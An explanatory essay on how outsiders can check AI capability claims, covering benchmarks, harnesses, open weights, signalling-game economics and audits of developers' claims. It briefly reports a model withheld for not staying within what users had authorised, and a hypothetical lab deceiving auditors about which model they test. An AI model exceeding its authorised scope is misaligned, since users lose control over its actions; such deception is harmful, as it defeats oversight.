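# Verifiable and unverifiable claims of AI capability

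## What a capability claim is and who needs to check it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular task at a particular level of success. AI companies make such claims when they launch a product, raise money or announce a scientific result. Rivals, governments, customers and investors then have to decide how much to believe, and how much they can check for themselves depends largely on what the company has released. Two announcements from the autumn of 2026 are near opposite extremes in how much outsiders can check.

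On 29 October the Paris company Mistral AI published its largest language model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all the test results at the release came from Mistral itself, but anyone with enough hardware can download the model and test it on whatever they like.

On 8 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and had been open for roughly 90 years. With *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published the proof and a version of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof's logic. The company described the model as "significantly more capable than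 GPT-6 Astra", its flagship product, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Outsiders can examine the proof but not the comparison with Astra, because OpenAI did not publish the model and none of them has used it.

Meta released Muse Spark Open for download but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta presents Muse Wonder as a frontier-level model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, but has given no performance data for it.

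### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the maker cannot alter or withdraw that copy. Publishing the weights is called an open-weight release. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mistral's licence, for example, lets people retrain the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement to sell it as a service.

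An API lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without holding the weights. Mistral opened one for Large 4 on 6 October, about three weeks before the model could be downloaded. During those weeks outsiders could ask the model any question, but Mistral controlled the machines, so outsiders had to trust the company about what was running on them.

Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints from the same training run can differ in ability, so a score for one may not hold for another sold under the same name.

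A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test, which supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and sets how many tries it gets. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised task completion 1.9 times as fast as before on Mind2Web, a test of computer use. The gain came from both a more efficient model and an updated harness, and a reader cannot work out from the single figure how much each contributed.

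Mind2Web is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. If a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

### What makes a claim verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. The paper grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had 59 authors, many of them at OpenAI and universities. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them followed those principles. The paper contrasts this with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical norms and give little weight to a manufacturer's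 publicity.

They gave three reasons for wanting claims that others can check. People affected by AI, and those who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and policymakers can also demand more of developers when claims can be checked. And developers who cannot verify one another's conduct may cut corners on safety for fear that competitors are already doing so. The paper called this a "race to the bottom". They also worried that the public would swing between blindly trusting and blindly rejecting claims nobody can check, and proposed that people's confidence should be in proportion to the evidence.

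They wrote mostly about developers' conduct on safety, security, fairness and privacy. One of their sample claims is a promise to follow specified rules on data use, which an auditor could test. Another is a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which barely meets their standard of precision. They conceded that developers' claims were often too vague to assess from public information. Their definition also fits capability claims, arguably better, since "the model scored 70% on this test" is easier to refute than most promises.

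Verifiability comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues used "verify" more loosely than in formal verification, which seeks mathematical certainty under stated assumptions. Most claims about AI can at best be shown to be likely or unlikely. To find where a claim is weak, they borrowed a method from safety engineering, which sets out the claim, the evidence, and the argument connecting the two. Strong evidence does little to support a claim if that argument fails, as the mathematics announcements of 2026 clearly showed.

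### The parts of a capability claim

The first thing to establish about a capability claim is what the system did, which can be harder than it looks. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium problem asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists as a rigorous object and that it predicts no massless particles; OpenAI claimed only the existence part. A committee of five physicists examined the submission. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but it is hard to determine whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee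 wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* still rejects the description of the result as half of the prize problem. A similar but milder problem arose with Navier–Stokes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

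Reliability is a separate matter, and one number seldom conveys it. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI said that the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. If the model failed every attempt at the remaining questions, its single-attempt average would also be 62.5%. If it got each of them right four times in five, the average would be 92.5%. A customer who plans to run each job once would want to know the single-attempt average.

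Readers need to know about an AI system's failures to judge how reliably it can achieve one-off feats. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others before it announced its Navier–Stokes result. On 6 October, it released a broader batch of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and added statistics on the number of problems attempted, without which nobody can calculate a success rate.

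The cost of a success affects what it means for other organisations. OpenAI reported that its agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after launch and used roughly 130 billion output tokens (units of text the model produces) on that problem, out of 300 billion across all the problems they tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates, which would put Navier–Stokes alone at about $6.5 million. The internal model's true running cost is unknown. The average result in the October batch took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Both are feats of research mathematics, but very few organisations could pay for September's Navier–Stokes proof.

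Cost comparisons between products need the same care. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a professional-work benchmark, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. It ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks where a fallback model replaced Fable. These differences don't make the comparison false, but a buyer who ran Fable at a lower setting might find a different cost ratio.

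The amount of human help is often the least clear part, because help can come long before anyone types a prompt. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts through OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to them. It denies having seen their work or looked up any user's data to solve the problem, and it points out that the two proofs differ significantly. But it conceded that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. A claim that a system solved a problem unaided therefore has to account for the choice of problem, any hint that a solution exists, and the training data. The Yang–Mills committee similarly found that OpenAI's proof did not properly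 credit the earlier work it rests on.

The date a system gained an ability matters as well. A published proof shows that the system had the ability by the time of publication, but it may have had it for months. For a rival trying to judge who is ahead, the length of that gap can matter more than the proof itself. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and, by his account, waited some time for a direct answer.

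### Ability and intention

Claims about what a system can do differ from claims about what it or its owner will do. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* is about the second kind. By his definition, outsiders can call a developer benign only if they are highly confident that it will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, enable others to cause one, or let thieves take its technology. They must be equally confident that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, that it is not planning harm, and that there would be visible warning if its plans changed.

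One genuine success shows that a system can do something, but no number of harmless runs shows that it will never do harm, though many such runs are evidence that harm is less likely. Like a safety claim, a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous can't be proven by testing, since the testers may have failed to draw the ability out.

Companies mix the two kinds of claim when they describe their products. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests concerning cyberattacks, which is a claim about behaviour. The figure describes the model as published, and it could change with further training, which the licence allows anyone to do. OpenAI's case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September was also mainly about behaviour. The company judged the model not good enough at staying within what its users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra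 AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Who has to decide, and what a mistake costs them

Customers have the easiest position. They waste money on a subscription, and perhaps on a failed project, if they believe a false claim, and they miss savings that competitors can get if they dismiss a true one. If the product has an API, a trial on their own work will reveal either mistake at fairly low cost.

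Investors need to check capability claims because they overpay if they believe an inflated one and miss gains if they reject a sound one. OpenAI, for example, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. But investors usually can't run the unreleased systems on which a company's price partly depends.

A false claim can lead rival developers to spend money. OpenAI's September effort, which used 300 billion tokens, began with a rumour that competitors had solved two Millennium problems. The greater worry is safety, since Brundage expects that developers who lack credible evidence of others' precautions will cut corners to avoid falling behind. But a developer that wrongly dismisses a true claim may plan its next year around a lead it no longer has.

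Governments face the greatest harm both from believing false claims and from dismissing true ones. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists warn that competition over the most capable models could become an "AI arms race", and say that trusted ways of checking claims could reduce the tension. A state that believes an adversary's exaggerated claim may speed up its own programme and frighten the adversary in turn. A state that dismisses a true claim may leave its networks undefended against a tool that already exists. Brundage adds that a military may want others to overrate its systems, for deterrence. How much proof to demand therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. A defence ministry can reasonably prepare for a threat on evidence that would not persuade a customer to switch supplier.

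### Routes to credibility

A claimant who doesn't want to rely on trust can supply evidence in several ways, each of which gives up some secrecy. The UN board calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff". A third-party evaluator, a body other than the developer that tests the model and reports the result, can see private material without publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this for governments. The evaluator still has to know what it is testing. Brundage gives the example of a lab that cheats by deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors.

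Cryptography offers ways to narrow that gap. A hash commitment is a short code computed from a hidden file and published so that anyone can later check the file against it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A secure enclave is isolated hardware that can certify which program it ran. A developer and an evaluator could use one to run code they have both read and agreed on, with a private model and a private test, and each would learn only the final result. The UN board considers some forms of this already possible but doubts that the confidentiality would hold against every state-level attacker.

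| Route | What outsiders get | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself | Ability on any task they choose | Whether they can match the maker's harness and settings |
| API access | Answers to their own questions | Ability on those questions, at a known price | Which checkpoint is answering |
| Third-party evaluator | A report from a body with special access | Results that the developer did not grade itself | The evaluator's independence, and which version it received |
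| Public leaderboard | A ranking under common rules | Standing against other models | Contamination, and tuning to the test |
| Checkable results | A product such as a formal proof | That the result is correct | Cost, human help and failed attempts |
| Cryptographic proof | A certificate about a hidden model | That a particular model produced a particular score | Whether the test measured the ability claimed |

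## How much an unsupported announcement tells a rival

Suppose a lab announces that its unreleased model can do a month of a skilled engineer's work unaided, but offers no weights, API or outside evaluator's report. Before the announcement, a rival put the chance that the lab had such a model at 0.3, based on the lab's past products, hiring and computing budget. The rival must now decide how much to change that estimate. Here, "strong" means that a lab has such a model, and "weak" means that it doesn't.

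Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, how much a rival learns from an announcement depends on how often a strong lab would make it compared with how often a weak lab would. Economists and political scientists have spent about fifty years studying what makes those rates differ.

### When an announcement costs nothing

If strong and weak labs both gain from looking strong, and neither loses anything by making the claim, both will make it. Suppose 30 out of 100 labs like this one are strong. All 100 announce, so 30% of the announcers are strong, and the rival's estimate of the chance that this lab is strong stays at 0.3. Economists call such a message cheap talk. It may be true, but the rival would have heard the same claim if it were false.

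An unsupported announcement can still carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, with consequences for both. The sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into blocks and reveals only which block contains the true one. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn.

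Suppose capability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every lab wants its rival's guess to be 10 points too high. Labs below 30 can call themselves "modest" and labs above 30 "advanced", and the rival will guess 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A lab at exactly 30 wants a guess of 40, which is 25 points from either, so the two words serve it equally well. Labs below 30 do better with "modest" and labs above 30 with "advanced", so no lab has a reason to misuse either word, even if nobody checks. If every lab wanted the guess to be 25 or more points too high, even this two-word system would fail and the rival would learn nothing.

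A company whose customers will soon try the product may want to exaggerate only slightly, since disappointed customers leave. A company trying to impress investors or frighten off a competitor probably wants the guess to be as high as possible, which puts the rival back at 0.3.

A claim can also be informative because of how people react when they believe it. The political scientist Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that even a purely verbal threat conveys information, because states know the dangers of changing how others see their intentions and threaten anyway when they are resolved enough. By analogy, a lab that announces a model able to break into well-defended networks invites regulation, and perhaps a crash programme by a competitor. The announcement is evidence of strength if a weak lab would gain too little from it to accept those risks. But alarming claims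 can also attract investors and government contracts, so the rival has to judge whether a weak lab would make the announcement anyway.

### What makes plain words costly

Anything that penalizes lying will keep some weak labs quiet, and the rival can calculate how much this raises the probability that an announcing lab is strong. If penalties stop half of the 70 weak labs from announcing, 30 strong labs and 35 weak ones announce, and the probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. If they stop nine in ten, only seven weak labs announce and it rises to about 0.81.

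In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik assumes that lying has some downside for the sender. This puts his model between cheap talk and models in which nobody can lie at all. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers allow for it. Senders at the top of the range all make the strongest claim available, so a receiver can't tell them apart. If AI companies behave this way, their announcements will be more useful for telling weak labs from middling ones than for identifying the leader.

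Damage to its reputation is one penalty a developer faces for exaggerating. Spence (1973) deliberately left reputation out of *Job Market Signaling* because his job applicants enter the market too rarely to become known for honesty. But there are few frontier AI developers, and they address the same listeners repeatedly, so a company caught exaggerating will have a harder time being believed later.

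But a false claim damages a company's reputation only if somebody eventually checks it. OpenAI's statement that its internal model was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra could hurt the company's reputation only if outsiders get to use that model. If OpenAI releases a later checkpoint instead, that checkpoint's performance won't settle whether the statement was true. Concern for reputation is therefore least likely to deter false claims about unreleased models. It is also less likely to deter a company that badly needs money this month.

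False or unsupported claims can also bring legal penalties. US securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, whether the company is listed or a private one raising money. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. Competitors can sue over false advertising too.

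These rules apply most strongly to precise statements. Courts tend to treat "our most powerful model yet" as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on, whereas "70% on this test" is a statement of fact that a court can find to be false. A lab that wants to be believed should therefore prefer wording it could be held liable for. A rival should also give a figure more weight in the registration statement for a US share offering than in an interview, because the company is liable to investors for a material falsehood in that statement even if it didn't mean to deceive them.

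Legal liability still leaves large gaps. It mainly protects investors, customers and domestic competitors, so a foreign government that spends billions in response to a false claim will usually have no case. To deter false claims, the penalty also has to be large relative to the gain, and a claim that adds 1% to the value of a $1.25 trillion company is worth $12.5 billion to its shareholders. Proving that a statement about a secret model was false tends to require the company's internal records, which outsiders rarely see without a lawsuit, an investigation or a whistleblower.

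### Signals that a weak lab cannot afford

A lab can also try to convince a rival by doing something expensive. Spence showed with a small example that whether this works depends on who finds it expensive.

Suppose an employer can't tell apart two kinds of workers, those who produce 1 unit of value and those who produce 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, and it doesn't increase what either produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

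- A less productive worker who reaches y* is left with 2 − y*, against 1 for not bothering. That worker stays out if y* is more than 1.
- A more productive worker who reaches y* is left with 2 − y*/2, and finds this better than 1 if y* is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a less productive worker who tried to pass as more productive would end up with 0.5 instead of 1. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is always right, although the education taught them nothing useful.

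If education cost both groups the same, no threshold would separate them. This is the condition people most often forget when they call something a costly signal. A $10 billion data centre shows that a lab has money, and perhaps that its investors have faith in it, but a rich lab with a mediocre model can buy one at the same price. A refund guarantee costs a lab more if its model is worse. If a lab promises customers $10 for every task its model fails, a model that fails one time in twenty costs it an average of 50 cents per task, and a model that fails half the time costs it $5. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* studies guarantees of this sort.

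The refund also shows that a signal need not hurt the honest sender much. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that a state's signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest state, regardless of how much it hurts the actual sender. When honest senders do lose something by signaling, the loss can be pure waste. In Spence's example, a threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 but leaves the more productive group worse off.

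Scholars of international relations have used the same reasoning to ask how a state can show that it means what it threatens or promises. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished between sinking costs, such as by paying for a troop mobilisation at the outset, and tying hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. In his models, leaders never bluff with either method. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) objected that mobilisation does both, since the money is gone whatever happens and the troops improve the odds of winning a war. Leaders can bluff in his model, which suggests that an expensive act does not always prove that a state means what it says.

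Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two properties can combine in four ways, so he added the two that were missing. Installment costs are future costs that the sender can't escape, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the sender can partly recover them by following through. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

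| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can the sender avoid or recover the cost? | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
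| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET's examples concern how a developer or government intends to behave, and most would tell a rival little about how good a model is. A lab with a weak model can also build a testing facility, for example. Of the four kinds of signal, tying hands is the easiest to adapt to claims about capability. A lab can promise a public demonstration on a fixed date, on tasks that somebody else will choose. A weak lab that made this promise would face either a public failure or an embarrassing cancellation. Until the date arrives, the strength of the promise as evidence depends on how much that embarrassment would hurt the lab.

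### Why capability is easier to prove than intention

Hard evidence is evidence that someone can produce only if the claim is true. A weak lab has zero probability of producing it, so a rival who sees it should raise its probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 1. Capabilities can provide hard evidence because a system that uses an ability can leave something behind, such as a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem. Intentions provide no comparable evidence, because a government that means to keep a promise may behave just like one that means to break it until the time comes to act.

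*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper draws on signalling games, in which a state has a hidden "type", here its willingness to exploit an overwhelming advantage. Restrained behaviour reveals the type if an aggressive state would have to give up too much to behave the same way.

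Powerful AI makes a government's pledges less credible in two ways. A pledge is credible only if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh what even a very aggressive government could gain, and the gains from AI-enabled dominance might be enormous. An aggressive government could therefore act restrained until it had the advantage, then break its pledge. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders are replaced or change their minds, so even a sincere promise may not last. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited.

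They think reassurance could still work. If an adversary is unsure that such dominance is possible, that the United States would reach it, or that it would want to use it, a modest increase in confidence could be enough to prevent a war. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the attack difficult or impossible, so that less depends on what the United States wants.

Neither problem affects a demonstrated ability. If a model proved a theorem in September, the proof is still valid in October, regardless of who runs the company or what it stands to gain.

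### What a test result is worth

Most evidence about AI systems falls short of proof. Suppose an outsider gives a lab's model a test that a strong lab would pass 95% of the time and a weak lab 10% of the time. If 30 of 100 labs are strong, then on average 28.5 strong labs and 7 weak labs pass. The chance that a lab that passes is strong is therefore 28.5 / 35.5, or about 0.80.

A failure would lower the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.02. A weak lab therefore has reason to fear the test, so a lab's agreement in advance to publish the result either way is some evidence that it is not weak.

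The figure of 0.80 holds only if the lab attempts the test once. If labs can try ten times in private and report only a success, a weak lab gets at least one pass about 65% of the time and a strong lab almost always does. A reported pass then raises the rival's estimate only to about 0.40. This can happen even when everything in the announcement is true, and a reader who doesn't know how many attempts there were can't tell which figure applies.

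A lab can have a similar effect by choosing the test, even if it reports every result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who starts out 30% sure that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge, reasoning correctly, then convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

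A lab that picks its own benchmark is in the prosecutor's position. Its ideal test is one that strong labs always pass and that weak labs pass as often as possible while a pass still convinces the rival. If the rival needs stronger evidence, the lab has to choose a test that weak labs pass less often. For a rival that won't act until it thinks the lab is strong with probability 0.8, weak labs can pass no more than about 11% of the time.

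### When silence counts against a lab

Now suppose every lab has evidence of exactly how good its model is. Showing the evidence is free, faking it is impossible, and everyone knows that every lab has it. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all the labs kept quiet, the rival would guess 50 for each of them, so every lab above 50 would gain by showing its evidence. Once those labs have done so, the rival guesses 25 for the rest, and those above 25 show their evidence too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst lab has no reason to show its evidence.

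Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of the full-disclosure result, with an argument he credits largely to Grossman. In his example, a salesman may withhold facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but can't state anything false. No salesman will settle for a worse impression than full disclosure would give. If some left a better one, buyers would on average overrate the products, and buyers who understand salesmen's motives don't make that mistake. Buyers therefore value every product as they would under full disclosure.

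Milgrom uses "extreme skepticism" to describe a buyer's assumption that anything the seller leaves out is bad news. When a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only meets it. Likewise, a lab that reports a score of "over 90%" should expect people to assume the score is 90%.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. It is useful to read a model launch the same way. If a company compares its model with a competitor's on six benchmarks and its smallest lead is two points, a sceptical reader will assume that it leads by at most two points on the benchmarks it left out and may be behind on some of them.

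Milgrom's result depends on strong assumptions. Something, such as a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law, must rule out false reports, and the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". AI companies seldom offer a way to verify that they have reported everything. A rival often doesn't know whether a lab has run a given test, or whether it has a new model.

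Milgrom suggested studying what happens when buyers can't tell how much the seller knows, and a small change to the example shows the effect. If half the labs, chosen at random, have no evidence to show, a weak lab with poor results can pass for one that hasn't run the test. Labs with evidence then come forward only if their quality is above about 41. The rival's best guess about a silent lab is also about 41, so silence is only a mild sign of low quality, rather than the admission of failure it was before.

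Cost stops the process as well. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 each analysed sellers or managers who must pay to disclose. For an AI lab the payment is mostly what a disclosure teaches competitors. Put that cost at 20 points for every lab, and go back to assuming that all of them have evidence. A lab of quality x gets x − 20 by disclosing. If all the labs below x keep quiet, the rival values each of them at their average, x/2. The lab at the cutoff is indifferent between the two:

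x − 20 = x/2, so x = 40.

Only labs above 40 disclose, so the rival guesses 20 for a silent lab. A rival who assumed the worst about every silent lab would underestimate nearly all of them. If the disclosure cost is 10, the cutoff falls to 20 and the guess to 10. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab discloses, so the rival learns nothing from silence and guesses 50 for every lab.

Disclosure in this example also leaves labs worse off on average, because 60% of them give up 20 points to be valued accurately. A lab at 60 would be better off if no lab could disclose, since it would get 50 instead of 40. It discloses anyway, because if it alone stayed silent, the rival would assume it was at 20.

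The least realistic assumption is that every lab loses the same amount by showing its evidence. The lab with the best methods probably has the most to lose by revealing them, and if the loss rises steeply enough as methods improve, some of the best labs will keep quiet along with the worst. A rival then couldn't interpret silence well without some idea of what the evidence would have given away.

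### Several audiences, and reasons to understate

The lab described so far wants to look as strong as possible to a single listener. Real labs address investors, customers, regulators, their own staff and several governments at once. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that the same signal can mean different things to different receivers, and that companies can't choose which of their visible actions others will read as signals. Patell and Guest give an international example. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, though a private firm had built the program.

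Some of these audiences give a lab reason to play down its abilities. A company may want investors to think its model can do a programmer's whole job, and regulators to think it is a helpful assistant. Yoder describes states facing a similar conflict. A state gains in bargaining by exaggerating how far it would go to get its way, but it gains in reassurance by looking more agreeable than it is, and it may be doing both at once on different issues. Yoder is writing about goals, so the parallel with ability is only partial, but here too a reader has to know which audience a statement was for before deciding whether to adjust the claim up or down.

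A claim can be more believable when audiences with opposed interests hear it together. A lab that publicly says its model can attack power grids may please some investors, but it must also answer to regulators who heard the claim. In private it could tell each group what that group wanted to hear, so a rival should usually give more weight to the public statement. But having several audiences does not always make a claim credible. Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* models a state, its protector and an adversary, using Taiwan, the United States and China as an example. It finds that a more powerful protector can make credible signalling impossible and so raise the likelihood of war. A lab that wants its own government to fund it or restrict its competitors may likewise shape its claims for officials rather than to inform rivals abroad, who must still interpret them.

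If strong labs understate their capabilities, an announcement can even be evidence of weakness. Suppose that half the strong labs among the 100 keep quiet, to avoid regulation or alerting competitors, while every weak lab boasts. Then 15 strong labs and 70 weak ones announce, and a rival who hears an announcement should lower its estimate from 0.3 to about 0.18. The 15 silent labs are all strong. Real weak labs don't all boast, so the effect would seldom be this extreme. But a rival who always revises upwards after a claim assumes that strong labs are more likely than weak ones to make it, which may be wrong where secrecy is valuable.

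## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

If a lab claims that its model "can do a month of a skilled engineer's work unaided" without saying which work, how often the model succeeds, or what counts as aid, a rival could test the model for weeks and still be unable to show that the claim is false. A claimant therefore has to word the claim precisely before choosing how to supply evidence.

AI developers often don't state their claims in a way that outsiders can check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers to see whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the developer had released alongside it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable on a six-field rubric made for the purpose. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions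 of the test procedure, and lack of access to the materials needed to repeat the test.

This is thin evidence for a precise figure. The audit has one author and a custom rubric, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. Another assessor might have judged differently, and 16 documents may not be typical. In *From Claims to Compliance*, another ICML 2026 paper, Mahule examined more documents, rating 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face) and 24 reports from the HELM benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two papers used different standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but in both, most claims did not receive the top rating.

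### What to write down

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, advises policymakers to examine the claim, the evidence and the link between them, which is much the same advice that Brundage and colleagues give. Doing this for a test score requires seven pieces of information.

| Item | What a full statement gives |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact model version and reasoning setting, and whether customers can use them |
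| Test set | Its name and version, the number of tasks run, and the reason for leaving any out |
| Harness | The instructions, tools, memory and internet access the model had |
| Attempts and budget | Tries per task, how they combine into one score, the token limit and the cost |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, who or what grades it, and how cheating counts |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and how the tester calculated it |
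| Human help | Hints, corrections, and any choices people made during the work |

### The model and the test set

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a table of scores for GPT-6 Astra and then kept changing it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the journalist Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that a score for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. The test measured how well the models could exploit recently discovered software flaws. OpenAI explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers) that it didn't sell for Sol, and it later restored the 5.5%. Astra scored 39.0% on the same test, which is about seven times the score of the Sol that customers could buy and about three times the score of the Sol that OpenAI could run internally.

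Forlini also recalls that in 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. A claim that names the checkpoint gives customers grounds to complain if they receive a different one.

The name of a test can be ambiguous too, because different groups may run different subsets of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the bug is fixed. The research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the tasks, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

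The missing tasks probably matter little here. Removing the 16 tasks Epoch left out would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved every task except those 16 would gain 3.2 points. But readers can work this out only because Epoch states which tasks it dropped.

A fully documented test can still be flawed. Epoch publishes its prompt, tools, token limits and a log of every change for SWE-bench Verified, yet it labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because of contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

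### The harness

On simple tests, the surrounding software may make little difference to scores. Popular testing programs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, word the instructions differently and use different settings for the randomness of answers. In a newsletter post giving their own views, Epoch AI researchers tried various combinations on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread. They also found that developers' published scores on this test matched independent runs.

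Harnesses matter much more when the model has to act. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers found that switching the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Two companies could therefore honestly report very different scores for the same model. For open-weight models, the score can also depend on which company hosts the model.

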